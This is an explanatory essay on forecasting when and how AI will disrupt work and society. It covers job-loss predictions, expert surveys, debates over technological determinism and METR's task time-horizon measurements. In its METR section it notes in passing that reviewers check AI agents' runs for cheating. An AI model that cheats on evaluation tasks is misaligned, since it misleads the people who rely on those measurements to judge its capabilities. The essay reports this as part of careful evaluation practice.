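# How far the timing and form of social disruption from AI can be predicted

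## What a prediction of disruption from AI has to say

Artificial intelligence (AI) may cause social disruption, meaning changes to work, income, institutions and ways of life so large that people and governments have to adjust. Company heads, economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have tried to predict this disruption using expert surveys, trends in computing power, economic models and the history of technologies such as electricity. Their predictions concern its timing (when it starts, how fast it proceeds and when it peaks) and its form (what kind of disruption occurs, who bears it and in what order). Forecasters disagree about both, and their estimates of timing differ by decades, partly because they often use the same name for different events.

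In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). It is hard to say what would prove this much-quoted prediction right or wrong, even though it sounds precise.

A prediction of disruption has to specify which event it means. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the same jobs first as ones that AI could "displace" and later as "disrupted". These are different outcomes. A firm that stops hiring juniors loses entry-level jobs without dismissing anyone, while a job in which AI does half the tasks is disrupted but still exists. Unemployment is a separate outcome, because people who lose one kind of work may find another.

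The date also shifts. Five years from May 2025 is May 2030. Amodei complained in the essay that some readers had missed the range and thought he was describing the present. In November 2026, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, still gave the window as five years, which would move its end to late 2031, and wrote of "some" jobs rather than "half". The prediction can't miss its deadline if the deadline keeps moving, and the loss of "some" entry-level jobs would surprise few people.

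A prediction that something "could" happen is compatible with a probability of 5% or 80%. Amodei wrote of the essay's warnings in general that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", though he also said he would bet "pretty strongly" against the labour market absorbing AI as it absorbed earlier machines. The second statement gives his opinion of the odds, but nobody can score it without a number.

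A prediction also has to specify whether it describes what happens if governments do nothing or what happens even if they act. This matters for Amodei's forecast because he said he was speaking out to make governments act. In the Axios interview he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue that AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he was calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income. If his warning led governments to prevent the disruption, his forecast could look wrong afterwards.

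Some apparent contradictions between forecasts disappear once their dates are clear. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Lichtenberg contrasted this with Amodei's warnings, and McCrory and Amodei do read the situation differently. But McCrory's year ends in July 2027, almost three years before Amodei's original window closes, so both forecasts could come true.

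### Capability, deployment and transformation

Much of the confusion about dates comes from running together three stages that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate in a report for the research organisation RAND:

1. *Capability existence*: the first time that an AI system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
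2. *Operational deployment*: the point at which people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working, before broad effects on society appear.
3. *Onset of societal transformation*: the point at which AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

Suppose a laboratory develops the capability to review legal documents as well as a junior paralegal. The system may stay in the laboratory for a while for legal or commercial reasons. Law firms then have to buy it, learn where it makes mistakes and decide who is responsible for them. Employment statistics would show fewer paralegals only after that, if at all. Because these steps happen at different times, a prediction about one can be right even if another step comes much later. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial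 general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, both of whom may be correct.

Predicting when disruption will come therefore also requires an estimate of how long it will lag behind capability. Amodei suspects that AI able to do most or all jobs will exist in much less than five years, and says he allowed up to five for the loss of entry-level jobs because some firms will adopt it slowly. Somebody who shared his date for capability but expected AI to spread as electricity did would put its main effects around the middle of the century or later, because productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. Sarma and colleagues warn against simply copying that lag, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT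 had 100 million users within two months.

The stages can also occur out of order. In 2025 Axios reported that company heads were discussing whether to hold back job listings until they knew if AI could do the work. A graduate who fails to get such a job is affected by AI before the capability exists. Some capabilities, such as cyberattack, can do serious harm long before most firms have adopted AI. This is why Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie safety measures to capability, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic effects.

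### How much hangs on the wording

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, shows how much a predicted date can change when the event is described differently. The survey covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. A journal version appeared in 2025, but they answered in autumn 2023, so the results don't reflect the three years of progress since.

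One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which Grace and colleagues call full automation of labour. That forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

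On paper, the 2047 and 2116 dates both belong to the capability stage, because both questions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". The 69 years between them therefore shouldn't be read as the time society needs to adopt the technology, though Sarma and colleagues come close to this reading when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every job.

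People in the same profession gave answers two generations apart to questions that mean nearly the same thing, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. The question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. People answering about occupations had also just thought about particular ones, including surgeons and truck drivers, which may have brought the difficulties to mind. Some may have been thinking of adoption despite the instruction to disregard it.

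The format of the question also affected the answers. Respondents predicted that machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task in 17 years when asked to name the year, but in 34 years when asked to give probabilities for fixed years. The published date of 2047 blends the two, so it deserves less trust than such a specific year suggests.

### Determined and predictable

The claim that disruption from AI is inevitable is independent of any claim about when it will come, though people who make the first claim often sound as if they are also making the second.

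An event can be certain to happen even though its date is very uncertain, as radioactive decay shows. An atom of carbon-14 will eventually decay. Carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,730 years, which means that an atom has a 50% chance of lasting that long and, if it does, a 50% chance of lasting as long again. The chance that it survives *t* years is 2 to the power −*t*/5,730. Even a physicist who knew everything about the atom could say only that it has a 10% chance of decaying within about 870 years and a 90% chance of decaying within about 19,000.

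School enrolment is the opposite case. An education office can usually forecast next year's number of pupils closely, because nearly all the children are already born, most are already in school, and families tend to do what they did last year. The number still isn't fixed, since parents can move away or teach their children at home, and a government can change the starting age.

Even a sound argument that nobody can stop AI does not establish when it will disrupt society. Likewise, a long record of wrongly predicted dates would not show that society is free to choose a different outcome.

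It helps to split a prediction into an end point, a date and a path. The end point is where things settle, the date is when they cross some stated line on the way, and the path is the route, including how fast change comes and who meets it first. Amodei notes that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and that the share is now in the low single digits. A forecaster in the 1770s who foresaw this would have been right, but the forecast would not have helped any farmer then alive. The path mattered more, because the decline was slow enough for people to move into factories and later into offices. The same decline within ten years would have been a disaster, even though the end point would have been the same.

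Amodei told Axios that AI is like a train that nobody can stop by stepping in front of it, but that people can still steer ten degrees. He treats AI's arrival as settled but part of its path as open.

### The vocabulary of forecasting

A forecaster who is unsure of a date can give a *probability distribution*, which divides 100% among the possible years, with a share for "never" if needed. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to double the rate of scientific and technological progress, among other things. His *80% interval*, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, runs from 3 to 100 years away, a range that the median alone would not show.

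*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single forecast isn't enough to check calibration, and Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts about AGI have been settled to check it in that field. Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days are more likely to be wet.

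A *superforecaster* is someone with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They have shown this skill on questions that resolve fairly soon, and it may not carry over to unprecedented events. In one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of one event if another happens. Forecasts of mass job loss depend on a chain of these. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) breaks the most alarmed position into three premises: AI becomes able to do most white-collar tasks, employers quickly replace people with it, and too few new jobs appear. Suppose someone gives the first premise a 70% chance, the second 70% if the first holds, and the third 70% if both do. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so a person can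 think each step likely and still think all three together unlikely.

Anthropic's economists published a set of conditional forecasts in September 2026. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that they put the American economy in January 2030 at $33.6 trillion without AI, and at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion under modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI improves itself and outperforms people at most knowledge work, and hardly any new jobs of that kind appear. *程序员转行电工？* (葛, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, adds that knowledge workers in this scenario fall from 62.2% of the labour force to 48.7%. Of the 13.5% of the labour force who leave knowledge work, 5.2 points find other work by 2030 and 8.3 points do not. The economists left government responses out of the model, so their figures show what might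 follow if the assumptions hold and governments do not respond. A forecast of 2030 would also need a probability for each scenario and a view of what governments will do.

### Four views

There are four broad views of the subject. They address partly different questions, so a person can hold more than one. For example, someone convinced that AI's course is fixed may have no idea when disruption will come.

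- *The course is already fixed.* Competition between companies and between countries drives AI along a path that nobody can do much to change, and that path will shape society.
- *Trends in capability give the date.* AI has improved regularly enough, as computing power and other inputs have grown, for a forecaster to extend the trend and estimate when it will cross a given threshold.
- *Adoption sets a slow pace.* Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who reject technological determinism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect transformative effects to take decades, because new methods, useful applications and adoption each move at their own speed.
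- *Nobody can forecast the date or the form with confidence.* The evidence is too thin and informed people disagree too much to justify a narrow range, so planners should prepare for a broad one.

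## The view that the course of AI is already fixed

Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate all work. In October 2025 its three founders argued in *The future of AI is already written* that nobody can prevent this (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and that this path shapes society.

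Their argument runs as follows:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses.
2. People discover the order of inventions rather than choosing it, which is why separate inventors, and even isolated societies, arrive at the same ones.
3. Humanity does not permanently give up a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute.
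4. AI that does a whole job by itself has this kind of advantage over AI that helps a worker do it.

It follows that AI will eventually do virtually every job. Barnett and colleagues also think this would be good, because it could bring abundance and much longer lives, but their prediction could be right even if that judgment is wrong.

### Whether inventions come in a fixed order

Everyone in this debate accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) attributed this to limits on what people know and what industry can make. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that could drive a mill needed large iron cylinders made with reasonable accuracy. Centuries later, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to make the piston fit. Other industries also have to supply the parts, and the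 capital for this takes a long time to accumulate.

This explains why the steam mill came after the hand mill, but it does not show that people had no choice about what to develop next. Barnett and colleagues rely first on simultaneous discovery for that stronger claim. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose 1961 paper on the subject Heilbroner cites, thought that such cases were the rule and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

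These cases are good evidence that no single inventor was indispensable. If Hall had never lived, the world would have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. They are weaker evidence that society had no choice, because Hall and Héroult drew on the same chemistry and lived in economies that rewarded the same product. Heilbroner, who believed in a fixed sequence, accepted that rewards affect the direction of progress. France and then Britain introduced the system of making goods from interchangeable parts, but it did not become established in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

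Historians also face a selection problem, because they can count the inventions that two people made independently and those that only one person made, but not the possible inventions that nobody made.

Barnett and colleagues also draw evidence from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax bureaucracies and professional armies. They also note that distant civilisations independently developed metallurgy, writing and the wheel.

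The wheel is a poor example for this view. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply named after John Calvin's doctrine of predestination, Luke Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals suited to pulling carts. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

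The Mesoamerican example refutes the claim that societies with similar problems end up with similar technologies. It is weaker evidence against the claim that technologies develop in a fixed order, since Mesoamericans did not skip ahead to anything that depends on wheels. It is still a serious warning for forecasters, because a society can know how something works for centuries without putting it to obvious uses.

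Barnett and colleagues say that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites are in place. Their example from AI is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train it became available only around 2020. A two-year gap in one recent case is weak evidence for a general rule. Drago mentions an astronomical calculator that the Greeks built in the second century BC, after which nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

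Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism before joining Google DeepMind, gave a better reason to expect short gaps in AI in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers had the main ideas for training neural networks long before they could do much with them, because computing cost too much. Once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to run experiments, researchers are unlikely to all keep missing the same breakthrough. The cost of computing therefore determines the period in which the breakthrough is likely to happen.

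Drago thinks people made more of a difference than this. Google published the paper describing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Wealthy donors first funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect a success. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. If Dafoe is right, they probably saved less time, since others would have had strong reasons to take the same steps as computing got cheaper. Either way, the order of inventions seems to be a real but loose constraint, so the claim in the Mechanize essay depends heavily on the word "roughly".

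### Why societies adopt technologies they could refuse

Even if technologies are invented in a fixed order, people won't necessarily use them. To explain which ones are adopted, Barnett and colleagues look at whether a technology has substitutes. They think countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams provide energy at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than the alternatives, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

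They find human cloning the hardest case. They accept that it looks like a counterexample, but argue that even fully developed cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. If so, its absence so far would be weak evidence about technologies that give an immediate advantage.

They also list bans that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press and Protestantism grew anyway. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but gave up within five years as the software spread online. They do not try to count the bans that succeeded, so their list can't show how often bans fail.

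Dafoe offers a mechanism, developed in doctoral research that led to a 2015 paper. He noticed that scholars who study the development of a particular machine see people making choices, while scholars who study whole centuries see patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. He compares the long-range scholars to a scientist who observes that the sea rises when the moon is overhead. Colleagues who study how wind and stones make waves would be wrong to dismiss this observation, but they can fairly ask how the moon raises the sea. Dafoe's explanation for technology is that an invention opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage by using the invention, the others have to follow or lose resources to that group.

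His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Japan went without guns for roughly two hundred years. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon on the shore and said he would return with more. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

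Japan could not refuse guns for ever, which supports Barnett and colleagues, but it did refuse them for about eight generations. The pressure to adopt a technology depends on somebody being willing and able to apply it, and for two centuries nobody forced Japan to change, partly because an island was hard to invade. Barnett and colleagues argue that a nation that rejects AI would quickly fall behind the rest of the world. That may be true of one nation acting alone, but if all the leading countries agreed on a limit and kept to it, there would be no such pressure for as long as the agreement lasted. Such an agreement may be very hard to reach, but the difficulty is political and does not follow from the order in which inventions arrive. Heilbroner likewise thought that determinism applied to a particular period, when markets and science drove technical change and public control of it was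 still rudimentary.

Nuclear weapons fit this conditional version better than the absolute one. Efforts to limit them did not prevent their invention or persuade the great powers to disarm. Yet only nine of nearly two hundred states have them, though many others could build them, and South Africa dismantled the ones it built. A forecaster in 1945 who expected every capable country to acquire the bomb would have been right that it would last, but would have greatly overestimated how far it would spread.

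Drago also disputes the distinction between technologies that have substitutes and those that don't, because people can create a substitute. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels for a long time, but governments subsidised it and investors backed it before it made commercial sense. Producers learned to make it more cheaply as they made more, and it now competes on cost. People still need energy, but they have changed how the world supplies it. Dafoe is sceptical about how widely such examples apply. He suspects that many claims that a losing technology could have won, including those about early wind power and electric cars, are overstated because the winner usually had better costs and benefits to begin with.

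Drago's most damaging criticism is that the thesis is unfalsifiable. If people adopt a technology, its advantage must have been decisive, and if they do not, either the advantage was too small or they have not had enough time. The essay's treatment of cloning is open to this criticism. But one can estimate a technology's advantage before anyone adopts it, for instance by comparing the cost of cleaning an office with robots and with people, so the thesis is testable in principle. Testing it in practice would also require a deadline, which the essay does not give.

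### How small events can select an outcome

Competition might push every society towards the same destination, but at some moments in history a great deal has depended on one person. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. If a few people and moments have so much influence, it seems rash to say that the future of civilisation is already fixed.

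Many accidents, however, leave no trace after a few years because other people and events compensate for them. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1983) worked out when small events cancel out and when they decide the result. His opening example is an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and no one cares which side of the road to use. Drivers choose a side at random at first, but as more of them keep to one side, the others have more reason to join them, and eventually they all do. A dog running into the road on the first day could determine which side they all end up using.

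Arthur's model applies this to two technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. Suppose half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. At the start, each buyer values their favourite 3.5 points more than the other technology. Each sale of a technology makes it worth one point more to everybody, perhaps because its makers have learned to improve it.

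Let *d* be the number of buyers who have chosen A minus the number who have chosen B. A buyer who prefers B will choose A once *d* is greater than 3.5. So until one technology leads by four, all buyers follow their own taste, and *d* moves up or down by one with equal probability. When *d* reaches 4, everybody chooses A from then on, and when it reaches −4, everybody chooses B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* analyses this process as a random walk between two barriers that *d* cannot cross back over.

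With these numbers, when A leads by *d* sales, the probability that it takes the market is (*d* + 4)/8. This is 1/2 at the start, 5/8 if the first buyer prefers A, and 3/4 if A gets two sales ahead. Lock-in takes sixteen sales on average. Before the first sale, an observer who knows everyone's tastes and every payoff can therefore be sure that a single technology will take over and can estimate how soon, but has only an even chance of predicting which one.

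If each sale instead makes a technology less attractive, as happens with hydroelectric power when builders run out of good dam sites, any lead tends to shrink. The effects of early accidents then average out, and the market settles into a predictable split.

Arthur defines "small events" as events that the observer does not know about. Someone who knew the exact order in which the buyers would arrive could calculate the winner in advance. The outcome in the model can therefore be fixed even though no real forecaster could predict it. This case is more troublesome than that of the carbon-14 atom because the missing information exists.

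The model also shows why timing matters for anyone who wants to change the result. In a simple case, all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 points to the first buyer and gains 1 with each sale, while B is worth 8 and would gain 3. The first buyer takes A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and every later buyer takes A too. The eleventh buyer gets 20 points from A, but would have got 38 from B if everyone had chosen B from the start. A subsidy of just over 2 points would have persuaded the first buyer to choose B, but persuading the eleventh would take more than 12.

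Arthur's journal article on the theory, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), added that expectations can make lock-in worse. People who expect others to choose a technology have another reason to choose it themselves, so confident talk about a technology's future can help it win.

### Whether AI must replace workers

The last premise of the Mechanize argument is that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. Barnett and colleagues give the example of cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers. They accept that AI will mostly assist people in the short run, because it is not yet good enough to replace them.

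Drago hopes that assistance can remain competitive. It has more individual customers than there are companies buying automation, so its makers could learn and improve faster, as producers of solar panels did. People threatened with automation would also be keen to buy tools that kept them employed. He admits that this market could collapse if too many people lost their income first, so he wants developers to act early.

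In Arthur's terms, Drago assumes that both kinds of AI improve with use and that neither has an insurmountable advantage, so an early lead could be decisive. Barnett and colleagues assume that full automation is so much better that early leads will not matter. Neither essay measures the gap between the two kinds or how fast they improve with use. One reason to favour Barnett and colleagues' view is that assistance and automation are much less separate than solar panels and coal. A company can use the same model to help an accountant and to do the accountant's work, so progress on assistance also brings automation closer. Drago observed in 2025 that assistance was more useful than automation, but AI agents have improved a great deal since.

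Even where automating a task is cheaper, some customers may prefer a human teacher or priest, and a law may require a human judge. Such exceptions would not save most jobs, but they are a reason to read "virtually all" as a prediction about economic incentives rather than a logical result. The prediction is strong for work where buyers care only about the output, and much weaker elsewhere.

Critics have pointed out that Barnett and colleagues have a stake in their argument. Their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, and Drago argues that Mechanize needs talented people to believe its goal is inevitable so that they will help achieve it. He adds that people who really believed this would not need to do anything. That does not follow, because someone can be sure of an event and still want it sooner, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that the remaining choice is whether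 to hasten automation. Drago also has a stake, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI aligned to individual users, one of the alternatives he recommends. These interests justify checking both arguments closely but are not grounds for rejecting them.

### Delay and prevention in 2026

Two events in 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a society is preventing a technology or only postponing it. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures that would restrict data centres, and sided against the data centres in nearly every case, according to a CNBC count cited in Political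 Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly take a leading AI product off the market, which is more control than the image of a roaring stream suggests. But it lasted nineteen days and affected the availability of two models, not the knowledge of how to build them. Barnett and colleagues allow for this sort of delay. A government withdrawal lasting years, while foreign competitors profited from similar models, would have been a better test of their view.

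The votes could have a longer-lasting effect because AI companies need sites for their computers. If developers build in the next county instead, the votes will mainly change who lives beside a data centre and pays for its electricity. If enough places refuse, computing will become more expensive and progress may slow. Neither result would mean giving up AI, and firms would keep adopting existing models even if development of new ones stopped completely. The votes do show that local opposition can affect the form of disruption, and perhaps its timing, without changing the eventual outcome.

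Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of technological determinism but objects that how a society reaches an outcome can matter enormously, even if the outcome itself is fixed. On Keller's account, Britain was always going to lose its empire. Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who had predicted only that all three would become independent would have missed most of what mattered to the people living there. Keller also applies this argument to the speed of automation, because faster automation gives society less time to prepare.

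Dafoe is cautious about how much deliberate steering can achieve. To speed up a safer technology, a person has to find two workable paths, predict the consequences of each and push on one that the market would otherwise neglect. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about safety helped to develop it, but Dafoe suggests that without their work, commercial demand might have produced a solution about two years later. A two-year difference is small in the course of civilisation, but it could matter a lot to a government that is still writing its unemployment policy.

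### A fixed end without a date

Heilbroner acknowledged limits to his own theory. He thought that scientists could describe the general technological capabilities of the next twenty-five or even fifty years, but he denied that anyone could draw up "future timetables" of discovery. He expected technology to determine which skills workers needed and how managers organised them, so the computer age would certainly have technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether it would also have capitalists or commissars.

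The founders of Mechanize are in a similar position. Barnett, one of them, guessed in an article that Drago quotes that human wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Barnett can be certain that AI will take over human work and still be very unsure what will happen to people's pay, let alone whether governments or investments would support those who could no longer earn a living.

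Erdil and Barnett have also disagreed about when AI would drive substantial economic growth. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a conversation from before they founded Mechanize, Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Their estimates were about twenty years apart, though they would soon sign the same essay about an inevitable future.

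Erdil's own estimate has since moved. His 2025 interview with Besiroglu on the Dwarkesh Podcast opened with the claim that AGI would take another three decades, which points to the mid-2050s. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by 27 November 2026 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is if anything a more demanding milestone than AGI, so he seems to have brought his forecast forward by about fifteen years in less than two years.

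Erdil also gave a probability of about 20% that AI would become better than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement. His opponent in the debate, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. Erdil considers full automation inevitable, but the argument about telescopes, aluminium and the Aztecs gives him no basis for choosing between 2040 and 2055. To estimate a date, he needs evidence about how fast AI is improving and how much further it has to go.

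## The view that the date can be modelled from trends in capability

Part of that evidence comes from groups that track the capabilities of the best AI systems. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the leading score at 161 in August 2026, rising by about 15 points a year. They link this rise to *effective compute*, the computing power developers use for training, adjusted for software improvements that get more out of it. In their model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

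The trend does not seem to depend on any one company. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 points to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At 15 points a year, OpenAI's lead was equal to less than two months of progress.

With exponential growth, some mistakes also shift a forecast date only a little. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every four months, and a forecaster expects AI to take over programming when the measure reaches 100. If the true threshold is 200, the forecast will be only four months early. If AI starts to do AI research, progress should speed up, so a forecast that extends the old trend would put the milestone too late. To reject such a forecast, a critic has to show that the trend will change or that the measure is the wrong one.

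### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that forecasters rely on most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

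1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The *50% time horizon* is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

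An agent's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four and 4 to 1 at two. Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 80%, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR once estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

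METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4 (2023), two hours for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), and 5 hours 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the best models could already do most of METR's tasks, and few of the tasks were long enough to tell those models apart.

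METR added much longer tasks in November, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon, the length of task AI can finish, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

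The estimated growth rate depends on the start date. In January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, the horizon grows less than fourfold in a year, whereas at the recent rate of one every 3.6 months it grows tenfold. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times a working week, or 5.6 doublings. If the horizon reaches a week in November 2026, it would reach a year in the summer of 2028 at the recent rate and in late 2029 at the long-run rate.

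*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, gives a reason to expect the slower rate to return. It attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it used little of their computing budget, but they cannot once it uses a large share. The post predicted the slowdown for 2026 or 2027, and the November figure shows no sign of it yet.

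Two statistical questions about the measure are whether the human times are accurate and whether a task that takes ten times longer is always harder by the same amount. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though this equals only about four months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time.

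Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons after GPT-4 probably came from models passing through this easier range. But the best models had passed it by early 2025 and their horizons have kept growing fast, so this effect cannot explain the whole trend.

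### What a week-long horizon means for real work

An AI with a time horizon of a week cannot necessarily do a week of somebody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so the time humans take on them is closer to what a new contractor would need than to what an employee who knows the project would need. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons differed widely between domains, so the results are better evidence for the rate of progress than for any particular horizon.

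Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's task suite. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

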